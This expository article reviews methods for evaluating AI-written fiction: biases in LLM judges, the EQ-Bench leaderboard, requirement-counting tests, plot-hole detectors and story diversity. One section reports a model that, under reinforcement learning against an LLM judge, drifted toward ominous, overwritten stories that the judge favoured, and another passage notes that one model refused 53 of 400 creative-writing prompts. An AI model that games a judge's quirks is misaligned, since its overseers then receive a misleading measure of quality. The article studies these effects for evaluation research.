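When asked about creativity, most of the trained judges mainly defaulted to "A". Zephyr after SFT instead confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

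A coding error made the other question read "The more better response is Response". When the check was repeated with correct grammar for the two SFT judges, they preferred the real story 95% and 97% of the time, so the error does not explain the difference between the questions.

The result matters because many studies ask model judges about creativity. It may not apply to the much larger models that researchers usually use, but the scrambled-story check is easy to run on any judge. A harder version of the check replaced the scrambled copy with a good story written for a different prompt. Even when asked which story was better and shown the prompt, the seven judges picked the story written for it only 50% to 70% of the time, so all of them would be close to useless for measuring prompt adherence.

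### A model's own writing and predictable writing

If a model judge prefers its own stories, a leaderboard based on its ratings will favour that model and perhaps related ones. Several studies have found such a preference, but it is hard to measure, because a model may also rate its own text highly when the text is good.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found another complication in measuring self-preference. When a judge gets a question wrong itself, it may well choose its own answer, but it might have chosen an equally wrong answer by another model just as readily. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Their method relies on knowing which answers are wrong, but stories have no correct answer, so a researcher would need people's ratings, or at least other judges, to find out whether a model overrates its own stories.

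The preference might also have little to do with authorship. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judge models give higher scores than people do to text the models can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Post-trained models write predictable text. If the same training also makes them favor such text as judges, a model that learned to write more originally could get a lower score.

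Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training made the writing more predictable. They measured each story's average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, using a model from the other family. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the base model's for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr.

The judges' preferences barely changed. Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted this equation for each judge:

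probability of choosing X = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (log length of X − log length of Y)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. When the question was which story was better, b was −0.057 for the OLMo-2 base model and −0.069 for the final model. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the preference for the more predictable one grew from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. For Zephyr, b was positive throughout and rose from 0.024 to 0.076, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With only ten prompts, the estimates are too rough to rule out that training increased the preference by about 5 percentage points for the pairs that differed most.

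Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so the more predictable story usually came from a more trained model. To separate predictability from training, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs by the same model that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. Raising the temperature, which makes the sampling more random, made the writing less predictable but also damaged the stories. In one, a character complains that a river is missing from a map that showed it a few lines earlier.

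The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a judge that prefers predictable text may sometimes just be avoiding stories with mistakes. They did not run a model judge on these pairs. No judge in the main experiment read stories by models from its own family, so the study does not show whether models favour stories from their own family.

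### When the judge sees a difference that readers do not

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge that did well in development but then disagreed with readers. The researchers asked whether reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, write stories with more psychological depth. They define psychological depth by five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, how much emotion a story provokes, and narrative complexity.

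The judge uses two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, all of them open models. For each of the five qualities, it uses the model and instructions that agreed best with people's ratings of 97 older stories. Its scores had a correlation of 0.646 with those ratings, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier judge based on GPT-4o. The 0.646 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the judge's settings using the same stories.

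The main test used 15 premises from r/WritingPrompts and 5 from Reedsy, a website for writers. The forum prompts were newer than the models' training data. Each of the 60 pairs matched a story by a reasoning model with one on the same premise by an older or simpler related model. The stories were 400 to 600 words long. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read each pair side by side, without knowing which model wrote which story, and chose a winner on each quality and overall. The judge scored each story on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5.

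| Pairing, 20 pairs each | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 |

The judge's results for GPT-5 could just exaggerate a real difference, since a count of wins does not show how large the difference is. If the judge gave GPT-5 a 4.1 and GPT-4o a 4.0 every time, GPT-5 would win all 40 pairs. But for DeepSeek, the readers leaned toward V3 while the judge leaned the other way, although the readers' preference could be due to chance.

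The readers hardly agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.07. Alpha had been about 0.72 on the older stories, which differed more in quality. Haste may explain some of the disagreement, since the fastest reader typically spent only 108 seconds reading about a thousand words and making six decisions for each pair. Individual readers chose the reasoning model from 36.7% to 80.0% of the time, but leaving out any one reader changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

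The researchers tried five combinations of judge model and instructions, and in all five the judge preferred the reasoning models, in 77.5% to 96.3% of comparisons. A researcher who checked the judge only against other judges would have been reassured that they agreed.

Sentence length may be part of the explanation. Stories with longer average sentences tended to get lower engagement scores (correlation −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. The correlation does not prove that sentence length affected the judge's ratings, because short sentences may go along with something else that raised the scores. Predictability is a less likely explanation, since the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama than the others. The bias was in the same direction in nearly every pair, so using 600 pairs instead of 60 would not have corrected it.

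### The EQ-Bench leaderboard

EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard is a well-known ranking in which a language model judges other models' writing. In its third version, each model answers 32 prompts three times, producing 96 texts. The prompts are longer and more specific than most on the forum. One from the previous version asks for a scene in which a famous actor with a fragile ego hides from photographers in a small-town Welsh bookshop. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, a summary of the test, lists humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual perspectives among the things the prompts are meant to test. The prompts target models' known weaknesses to make the differences between models easier to see.

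The judge first scores every text against a rubric, which gives a rough estimate of a new model's rank. It then compares the model's texts with those of models ranked near it. For each criterion, the judge picks a winner and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs. A program converts the results into an Elo rating, giving bigger wins more weight. As the rating changes, the model is compared with the models now closest to it, until the rating settles.

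The second step is there because rubric scores do not separate the best models well. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes head-to-head comparison as the easier task. It also describes a test for judges, in which a judge scores texts by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. One measure of success is how closely the judge's scores match the models' positions on other leaderboards. A judge could do well on this measure by recognising generally capable models, without being good at judging fiction.

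On 27 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had an EQ-Bench rating of 2,215.9 and GPT-5.5 had 2,024.3, according to EVY, a writing service that tracks the leaderboard. Both developers have since released newer models, so these figures no longer describe the top of the field. Under the usual Elo formula, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, a difference of 191.6 would mean that Claude Opus 4.7 wins about 75% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. EQ-Bench's ratings also reflect the size of each win, so the actual share may differ.

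The judge is itself a Claude model. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* identifies it as Claude Sonnet 4, while Surge AI identifies it as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the leaderboard's documentation, as quoted by Wombatech, EQ-Bench shows each pair in both orders to limit the effect of position and shortens long texts to limit the effect of length, but does not correct for a judge's preference for its own writing. Claude Opus 4.7 may well be the better writer, but a judgment from another developer's model would be more convincing evidence.

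Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. Surge AI sells human ratings and runs a competing leaderboard with expert judges, so it has a financial interest in that result.

Elo ratings are also easy to misread. They depend on which models are being compared, and Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* points out that a model's rating can change even when its stories don't, so a rise of 50 points between two dates may not mean that anything improved. One LLM Stats list apparently mixes Elo ratings with rubric scores, since it puts Grok-4.1 Thinking first with 1,721.9 and a Qwen3 model third with 87.5.

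EQ-Bench publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating in a companion test of emotional intelligence. The interval indicates how much the rating might vary if the same judge made a different sample of comparisons, but not how much the ranking would change with another judge or with human readers.

### Training a model to please the judge

Small biases in a judge matter more when a model trains on the judge's decisions. *Right in the Right Way* describes an experiment in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 first learned to imitate forum stories from WritingPrompts. It then wrote its own stories, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared each one with the human story for the same prompt. The model received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its story and 0 if not, and reinforcement learning made the kinds of story that won more likely.

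The researchers measured the final results with a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, and different instructions, to avoid rewarding a model that had only learned this judge's quirks. By that measure, training increased how often the model's stories beat the human ones, but the model's stories also became much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten or overly descriptive, compared with almost none of the human stories.

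The second judge evidently did not penalize this style enough to stop the win rate from rising. Two judges from different companies can both give high scores to dark, ornate prose, so changing the judge is only a partial safeguard. A win rate also comes from comparing individual stories, so it can't show that a model writes little besides ominous ones, each of which may be good on its own.

The researchers' remedy, which they call VARL, adds a second model, the discriminator. It learns to tell the writing model's stories from human ones, and its estimate becomes part of the reward:

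reward = (1 if the judge prefers the model's story, otherwise 0) × probability that a human wrote it

A winning story that the discriminator rates 20% likely to be human-written earns a reward of 0.2, and a losing story earns 0 whatever its rating. If the model starts to write mostly ominous stories, the discriminator learns that an ominous story is probably the model's, and the reward for writing another one falls.

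The discriminator gets short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text. This is because a version that got the full text relied too much on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than the judge's reward alone did. The stories were more varied and closer to human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing. The more common remedy, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, worked less well. It applies to each token separately, and a model can drift towards gloomy stories without making any single word very unusual.

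After training, the judge still preferred the human story nearly four times out of five. GPT-5.5 also labelled the features that the researchers used to measure variety, so the preference and variety results both depend on model judges. The researchers do not report whether people liked the new stories more than the old ones.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) train models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the others guess which words on the board it refers to. The reward depends only on whether another model guesses the right words, so nothing has to judge the clue's quality, and an impressive style earns no reward. The largest of the three models, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on eight of ten creativity tests, while the two smaller ones became less creative and better at reasoning.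 A good clue connects distant ideas, which is also useful in fiction, but the game doesn't reward keeping a plot or a character consistent.

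## Testing prompt adherence, plot and character consistency

Researchers can look directly for faults that a judge's preference between two stories doesn't identify, such as ignoring half the prompt or describing a dead character as alive. They can list what the prompt asked for and count how much of it the story includes, or search the story for statements that cannot all be true. Other people can check these results against the text, which they can't do with an overall impression.

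### Counting requirements

Many forum prompts are unsuitable for tests that count how many requirements a story meets, because a prompt like "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest" requires almost nothing. People who design these tests therefore write prompts with many explicit requirements.

The Lech Mazur Writing benchmark assigns ten elements to each story: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. In the original version, as Epoch AI describes it, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and seven language models graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. Six questions covered aspects of the writing, such as plot and originality, and the other ten covered how well the story integrated each element. If the questions count equally, the elements make up more than half of the score. A 450-word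 story has an average of 45 words per element, so the test partly measures how well a model can fit many required elements into a short story, which few authors need to do.

Epoch AI's record of the benchmark ends with the 8 August 2025 leaderboard, which covered 50 models. The benchmark now compares pairs of stories written from the same ten elements, and language models judge which story is better and by how much. A statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry converts these margins into ratings, where 0 is the average of the models compared. A win no longer shows how many elements the losing story left out.

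In April 2026, GPT-5.4 led the 23 models rated in the Mazur test with 4.04, Claude Opus 4.7 had 3.34, and Grok 4.20 came last with −5.72. All three companies have released newer models since. EQ-Bench, which uses a Claude judge, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 well ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 that month, so the order at the top depends a good deal on the prompts and judges. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 53 of the 400 prompts in the Mazur test, and its rating excludes them. A test of prompt adherence should arguably count refusals as failures to follow the prompt.

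### Naming an element and building on it

A story can mention everything its prompt asks for without making much use of it. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) measured mention and use separately in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. One of their 160 tasks asks for a story about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must be in the second person and include the phrase "cold silicon dawn". It must show that she is really an android with a broken memory chip, and end with her opening a hidden room full of sleeping children.

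One story could reveal in its second paragraph that you are an android, then return to describing the ship and end at the hidden room. Another could have you skip every meal without wondering why, and realise only when you see the children that there are other humans and that you aren't one. Both stories meet every requirement, but the ending serves a purpose in the plot only in the second.

Singh and colleagues gave each task to six small open-weight models twice, once with all the requirements together and once with the requirements given one at a time over five to nine turns. In the multi-turn version, the model wrote or revised the story after each requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did most of the scoring, without being told which method had produced a story. They scored each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1 and rated the story's structure and coherence from 1 to 5.

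| Measure | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.852 | 0.742 |
| Structure and coherence (1–5) | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Craft (1–5) | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Originality (1–5) | 2.45 | 2.53 |

They also combined the first two measures:

combined score = share of requirements met × (structure − 1) / 4

A story that meets all six requirements but scores 2 for structure gets a combined score of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while a story that meets five and scores 4 for structure gets 5/6 × 0.75 = 0.63. On average, the models kept 71.2% of their combined score when they received the requirements one at a time. Google's Gemma 4 12B kept 87.8%, and IBM's Granite 4 H Tiny kept only 45.4%.

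The lower structure scores could come from the missed requirements, since a story without its planned reveal may well be poorly structured. Singh and colleagues therefore looked at the 180 of 960 pairs in which both versions met the same share of requirements. The gap in structure halved, from 0.48 to 0.24. These pairs are not typical, because models usually met fewer requirements when they received them gradually. In this subset, the gradual versions did better on originality, genre and characterization, and equally well on craft. The selection thus seems to favour the gradual versions, which makes their remaining weakness in structure more convincing.

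Three raters who read 50 of the pairs also noticed the difference, scoring the all-at-once stories 0.53 higher for structure. This is probably because a model that is told about the hidden room last has already written a story that doesn't lead there. It can add the room at the end and get the same mark on a checklist, but it would have to rewrite the beginning to prepare for the room properly.

### Damaging a plot on purpose

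Checking a plot is harder because nobody has a list of everything that could go wrong. One solution is to plant a known error in a sound story and test whether a reader or program can find it. Swapping neighbouring sentences is a crude version of this.

*Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation* (Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a five-sentence story in which Jenny goes fishing, catches nothing, packs up and goes home disappointed. Earlier researchers would damage such a story by replacing a whole sentence with one about songwriting, or by changing "packed it up" to "unpacked it up". A program trained to recognise damaged stories can learn to spot these clumsy edits, but that does little to help it detect a fluent story that makes no sense.

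Ghazarian and colleagues damaged the plot instead and had a language model write the story from it. They reduced each sentence to a few keywords, then changed the keywords in four ways:

- They reversed events that normally come in a fixed order, such as working and getting paid.
- They put opposites next to each other.
- They repeated parts of the plot.
- They inserted unrelated plot points.

In the new version of Jenny's story, she brings her worms and a chair and decides to play with them. The grammar is fine, but the plot is wrong. The researchers kept the stories of this kind that a classifier was least able to distinguish from human writing, and trained a scorer on them. They report that its scores matched human judgments much better than those of scorers trained on more crudely damaged stories.

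Some of the damage did not work as intended. An inserted pair of opposites, "unsuddenly" and "suddenly", came out as "suddenly, suddenly". In another story, an unrelated plot point about vendors, games and rides became a reasonable part of a trip to the mall. When the writing model repairs the damage, the training data contains a sound passage labelled as bad.

### Plot holes in fairy tales

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted subtler errors and had people check them. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story shows to be false. If F is everything that is true in story f, then the statement φ is an error when:

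isTrue(f, F without φ) ⇒ isTrue(f, not φ)

Readers also use what they know about the world. Unless a story has ghosts, they will assume that a dead man cannot answer the door, even if the text doesn't mention it.

To plant an error, a language model divides a story into three acts and picks a fact from the first, such as a character's nationality. It avoids trivial facts and ones that the whole story depends on. The model then rewrites the story as if the fact were false. Joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts produces a story that contradicts itself. After automatic filtering, at least three people judged each error. About 30% of the stories still failed, which is a good reason not to trust planted errors that nobody has read.

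The finished test has 207 stories with errors and 207 without, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 longer stories, averaging 2,703 words. Models first had to classify each story as having an error or not. For a stricter score, they also had to identify a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicted.

| Reader | Short stories: right answer | Short stories: strict score | Long stories: right answer | Long stories: strict score |
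|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 64% | 0.58 | 56% | 0.42 |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.51 |

On the short stories, the best model matched nine undergraduates, who had read 50 of them. On the long stories, no model did much better than it would have by always answering "no error". Longer reasoning rarely helped. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote over 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and its strict score on the short stories fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong guess about an error and kept defending it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

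The students mostly overlooked details, while the models reported errors that weren't there. The models treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, miscounted the characters still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a plot hole when a character said he wouldn't try any suit more than once and then tried on several different suits.

False alarms matter when researchers use a detector to measure how often models write plot holes. Ahuja and colleagues had several models retell fairy tales in a modern setting, then ran their best detector on the results. It flagged 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, but also 14% of the original stories. If the originals have no plot holes, all of that 14% is false alarms. The detector's 74% accuracy on the short stories then implies that it catches about 62% of real errors, and the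 true share p of flawed stories follows from:

share flagged = 0.62 × p + 0.14 × (1 − p)

For GPT-4o-mini this gives a p of about 0.81, far above the 53% the detector flagged. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it gives 0.27, the same as the raw figure, because the missed errors and false alarms cancel out. The calculation assumes that the detector works as well on modern retellings as on fairy tales, which is doubtful. A talking horse is normal in a fairy tale, but characters in a modern town should be surprised by one. Still, the raw percentages are clearly not estimates of how many stories contain a plot hole.

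### Searching new stories for contradictions

Planted errors show how well a detector works, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in stories that models had written freely. Their test, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, which a language model wrote from existing stories, including some from WritingPrompts. Each prompt asks for 8,000 to 10,000 words, more than ten times the length of a typical forum story.

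OpenAI's o4-mini checks each story in five passes, one for each category of error. In each pass it picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and classifies each pair as contradictory or not. It has to quote both passages for every error, so a person can check the result.

To test the checker, the researchers had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, with 200 errors in each category. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for errors.

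| Category | Example | Found by the checker | Found by the novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Someone forgets an old friend | 61% | 24% |
| Facts and details | Green eyes turn brown | 63% | 7% |
| Timeline and plot | Snow falls on a July afternoon | 60% | 20% |
| World and setting | A wizard breaks the rules of magic | 57% | 9% |
| Narration and style | "I" becomes "he" in mid-scene | 35% | 9% |

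The checker found 55% of the planted errors overall, and 88% of its reports matched one. The true share of correct reports may be higher, because the model that wrote the stories probably added some contradictions by accident, and reporting one of those counted as a mistake.

Li and colleagues conclude that the checker is far better than human experts. Their human figures are weak evidence for this, even setting aside that they report the novelists' overall success as 17.1% in one place and 13.9% in another. The novelists earned $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days. Working ten hours a day, they would have had six minutes to read each story, copy out the contradictory passages and explain them. An editor with an afternoon for each story would surely find more contradictions.

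The checker's results also look much better than the near-chance results on long fairy tales, but half of the fairy tales had no error, and models lost points for reporting one in those. Every story in the checker's test had planted errors, five on average, so the test gives little evidence of how often the checker would report an error in a story that has none.

The table shows the checker's results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

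| Model | Average words | Errors found per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o averaged the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. The error rate per 10,000 words corrects for the difference in length. It does not measure how well the models followed length instructions, and GPT-4o wrote only about an eighth to a sixth of the requested length.

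The other main score in ConStory-Bench ranks the stories for each prompt by this quantity:

words / (1 + errors)

A 10,000-word story with one contradiction scores 5,000, while a 4,000-word story with none scores 4,000. The longer story is closer to the requested length, but a score that ranks it higher doesn't measure consistency alone.

For GPT-5, the checker found about one error in every eleven stories. If it misses nearly half of the real errors, as it did with planted ones, the true rate might be one in every six. That is low for stories of 9,000 words, and hard to reconcile with the researchers' general conclusion that most models struggle to stay consistent. Across models, errors were most common in factual details and the timeline.

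The researchers also found that two Qwen models were less certain about their next words in passages with errors. Average entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, was 12% higher in these passages than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. They suggest checking passages with high entropy. However, a model is also uncertain whenever it invents a name, a date or a colour, and contradictions are mostly about such details. Comparing the errors with correct statements of the same kind would show whether entropy is higher for errors or for any detail of this kind.

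### Which discrepancies are errors?

A checker that compares pairs of passages can find discrepancies, but it also has to decide which of them the story intends. Here is an invented story with three:

> I never touched my brother's money. Owen kept it in a blue tin above the stove, eleven hundred dollars, and he hadn't lent anybody a cent since Dad lost the house. In March the river took the Hallorans' place. Owen stood in their yard a long time, looking at the mud line on the kitchen wall. Then he went home, took the red tin down from above the stove and gave it to them. Mrs. Halloran counted the money twice and thanked him for the six hundred. Owen looked at me. I said mice will eat anything, and kept my hands in the pockets of my new coat.

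The tin changes from blue to red. Nothing explains the change and nobody reacts to it, so a checker should flag it.

Owen refuses to lend money and then gives all of it away. A checker should not flag this change of character, because he has a motive. His own family lost a house, and he has just seen another family lose theirs in the flood. Without the flood, the same change would be a fault.

The money shrinks from $1,100 to $600, although the narrator claims never to have touched it. The narrator is lying, as Owen's look, the silly excuse and the new coat show. Without those clues, this seems the worst of the three discrepancies because it involves exact numbers and a flat denial. Flagging the missing $500 as an error would be a misreading of the story, and correcting it would ruin the ending.

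It helps to ask whether anything in the story responds to the discrepancy. Owen notices the missing money, but nobody notices the colour of the tin. This doesn't settle every case, because a subtle author may let a narrator's lie pass without comment. Some contradictions in good fiction are also mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues mention Dr. Watson's war wound, which is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

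Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't tell a deliberate contradiction from an error. In one of their examples, a girl known for her shyness loudly praises herself to the class, and her classmates are astonished. The researchers count this as an error, although the astonishment suggests that she is acting out of character on purpose. In another example, John goes to the cinema, and the next morning he tells his colleagues about last night's film and the crowded evening show. The researchers list this as a contradiction in the timeline, but the statements agree. They also instruct the checker to look for characters who remember events that the story has not mentioned before, which is how most fiction introduces a character's past.

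### Facts and beliefs

A character can also be wrong without lying. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a desk drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is out. When Leo comes back, he should look in the drawer. A checker with a single list of facts would flag this as an error, because the key is in the book. It would also accept a story in which Leo walks straight to the book, although he has no way of knowing the key is there.

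The memory system introduced there, NarraWorld, therefore keeps the facts of the story separate from each character's beliefs. It also records unresolved plotlines and possible ways to continue them. A writing model receives the relevant records before it writes each new passage.

The researchers tested NarraWorld on 200 ConStory-Bench prompts, with GPT-5 as the writer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. GPT-5 made 1.35 errors per 10,000 words when it had only an outline, a summary and the previous passage. It made 0.20 with the full text so far and 0.19 with NarraWorld. Most of the errors GPT-5 made with the least context therefore came from not having the earlier text, and any memory of that text that works well removes them. Human readers also found almost no difference between the full text and NarraWorld, with 0.096 and 0.095 errors per 10,000 words. They found about half as many errors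 as the judge, either because they missed some or because the judge flagged passages that had no error.

The results differ on one point from those of Li and colleagues, who found that most models made more errors when they invented a story from a minimal premise than when they continued, expanded or completed one. In the NarraWorld experiment, inventing a story led to fewer errors than continuing one (0.14 against 0.26 when GPT-5 had the full text). However, this experiment used stories written in segments, a different judge and only 50 stories per task, so it remains unclear which task is harder.

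In the continuation test, a model continues human-written stories from 168 points, and the judge uses a human continuation as the standard. Besides separate marks for continuity, the judge gives broader scores out of 100. For plot, GPT-5 scored 80.0 with the full text, 78.9 with NarraWorld and 77.1 with only the outline, summary and previous passage. Limiting a model to those three sources lowered the plot score by only about three points here, but multiplied contradictions almost sevenfold in ConStory-Bench. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different stories, but a broad score can easily miss a problem that is obvious from an error count.

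Across the evaluations, the judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.55. The judge may mark down a consistent story for taking a different direction from the human continuation, which is a risk with any single reference.

In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) give a model ten attempts, compare the rise and fall of suspense or humour in each with that in the human version, and count only the closest. This is fairer to a model whose first idea differs from the author's, but it also rewards a model whose attempts vary widely, since one may come close by luck. The researchers also found that fine-tuning a model directly on human stories sometimes brought this rise and fall closer to the human pattern but lowered coherence by up to 30%.

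### Length, and what 150 words hide

In ConStory-Bench, the number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with story length. It would have grown faster if every pair of facts were equally likely to conflict. Doubling a story from 100 facts to 200 would raise the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900 and roughly quadruple the errors. Perhaps the growth was slower because most facts have nothing to do with one another, or because the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

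The positions of the reported errors give some reason to suspect that the checker misses contradictions late in a story. For most of the types reported, the original fact came 20% to 24% of the way through the story on average, and the contradiction at 34% to 49%. If contradictions were spread evenly over the text after the fact, they would average about 61%. Models may repeat a detail most often soon after introducing it, and so have more chances to get it wrong early. But a checker that misses more errors near the end of a long story would produce the same pattern. Planting the same kinds of error early and late in a story would show which explanation is right.

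The distance between a fact and its contradiction explains why the older studies found so few contradictions. Geographical contradictions had the widest average gap, at 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. Switches of perspective had the narrowest, at 4.7%, or about 420 words, which is still longer than an entire 150-word story.

A 150-word text can contradict itself, as the story about the tin shows, but it has hardly any room for a dropped subplot or an unsolved mystery. Cutting a sound story short can also make it look faulty. If a researcher cut the story about Owen after Mrs. Halloran's thanks, raters would see only that $1,100 had become $600, and they could reasonably mark the story down for an arithmetic mistake.

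## Comparing many stories written to the same prompt

Most of the tests so far score one story or compare two, so a model could do well on them and still write nearly the same story each time. Suppose three people each write a story from the prompt "The town clock has started running backwards, and nobody can stop it", and a model writes three.

| Writer | Plot | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A bookmaker takes bets on what will happen when the clock gets back to the day it was built | 3.9 |
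| Person 2 | Two boys who jammed the clock watch in horror as a church forms around it | 3.4 |
| Person 3 | A bus driver insists on keeping to the clock and loses his job | 2.8 |
| Model | A widowed clockmaker climbs the tower, finds his wife's last letter and lets her go | 4.2 |
| Model | A clockmaker's daughter climbs the tower, finds her father's diary and forgives him | 4.1 |
| Model | A retired clockmaker climbs the tower, finds a photo of his lost son and says goodbye | 4.3 |

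The model wins all nine comparisons with a person, but its stories all share a plot, while the human stories all have different ones. Distinct-n would not detect the shared plot, because none of the stories repeats its own wording.

A simple measure of sameness is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) calls this the collision probability. In the example, all three pairs of model stories have the same basic plot, while none of the three pairs of human stories do. Real stories rarely match so neatly, so researchers need a way to judge how similar two plots are.

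### Which story is closer?

Throughout their study, Thennal and Hatzel asked which of two stories was closer to a third in its themes, events and outcome. For each of 44 forum prompts, they had two human stories, posted within 15 minutes of each other, and two stories by each of ten models. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, several mid-sized open models, and three versions of the small OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training.

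Two people answered the question for 100 sets of three stories and agreed on 86% of them. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement, so agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.72, much higher than for most ratings of single stories. Agreement fell to between 73% and 76% when the two candidates came from different models and neither model had written the reference story.

For the full comparison of 53,240 sets, GPT-5 summarised every story and a program compared embeddings of the summaries. This method matched the annotators' choices 82% of the time. When the reference story was by an open or closed model, that model's other story was more similar to it than a story from another source 80% to 90% of the time, except for Kimi K2.5, at 73.9%. For human stories the figure was 30.8%, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

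One would expect a human rate below 50% if the models' stories lie somewhere in the middle of the human ones. Imagine that plots are points on a line, with two human stories at 0 and 10 and a model's two stories at 5.0 and 5.1. Each human story is closer to the model's stories than to the other human story, so the human rate is 0%. The model's rate is 100% because its two stories are closer to each other than to either human story.

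Replacing that model with one whose stories are at 30 and 31 raises the human rate to 100%, although neither human story has changed. Thennal and Hatzel found a similar effect when they compared people with one group of models at a time, using only the choices GPT-5 was most confident about. The human rate was 6.8% alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and the other leading models, 21.6% alongside the mid-sized open models and 50.0% alongside the small OLMo models. They conclude that the leading models write a kind of average story, which resembles individual human stories but lacks the variety among them.

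The rates for models also depend on which stories are in the pool. The OLMo model from the first stage of post-training chose its own story only 62.6% of the time in the full comparison, but some of the competing stories came from two closely related models. The human stories may also be unusually varied, since they were all popular on a forum whose voters tend to favor surprising stories.

### Remedies that seemed to fail

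Thennal and Hatzel tried to make the models' stories more varied. In one experiment, they showed each model all the earlier stories by the models in its group and asked it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they mostly remained more similar to one another than to other models' stories. The models' stories as a whole also remained far more similar to one another than to the human stories.

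The other remedies did little better. Changing the threshold for nucleus sampling had no consistent effect on the small OLMo models. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 99.2% to 76.9% for the model from the first stage of post-training but hardly changed it for the two later models. Letting models reason before writing made little difference.

These results don't rule out a useful improvement, because the rates measure which story is closer but not by how much. If the model with stories at 5.0 and 5.1 wrote stories at 4 and 6 instead, they would be 20 times as far apart, but the model's rate would stay at 100% because each would still be closer to the other than to either human story.

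Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, measured the distances themselves. They took 87 forum stories by different authors, written from three prompts that asked for about 100 words, and had three models write 50 stories for each prompt. They calculated the average similarity of two human stories and of two stories by the same model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combined them:

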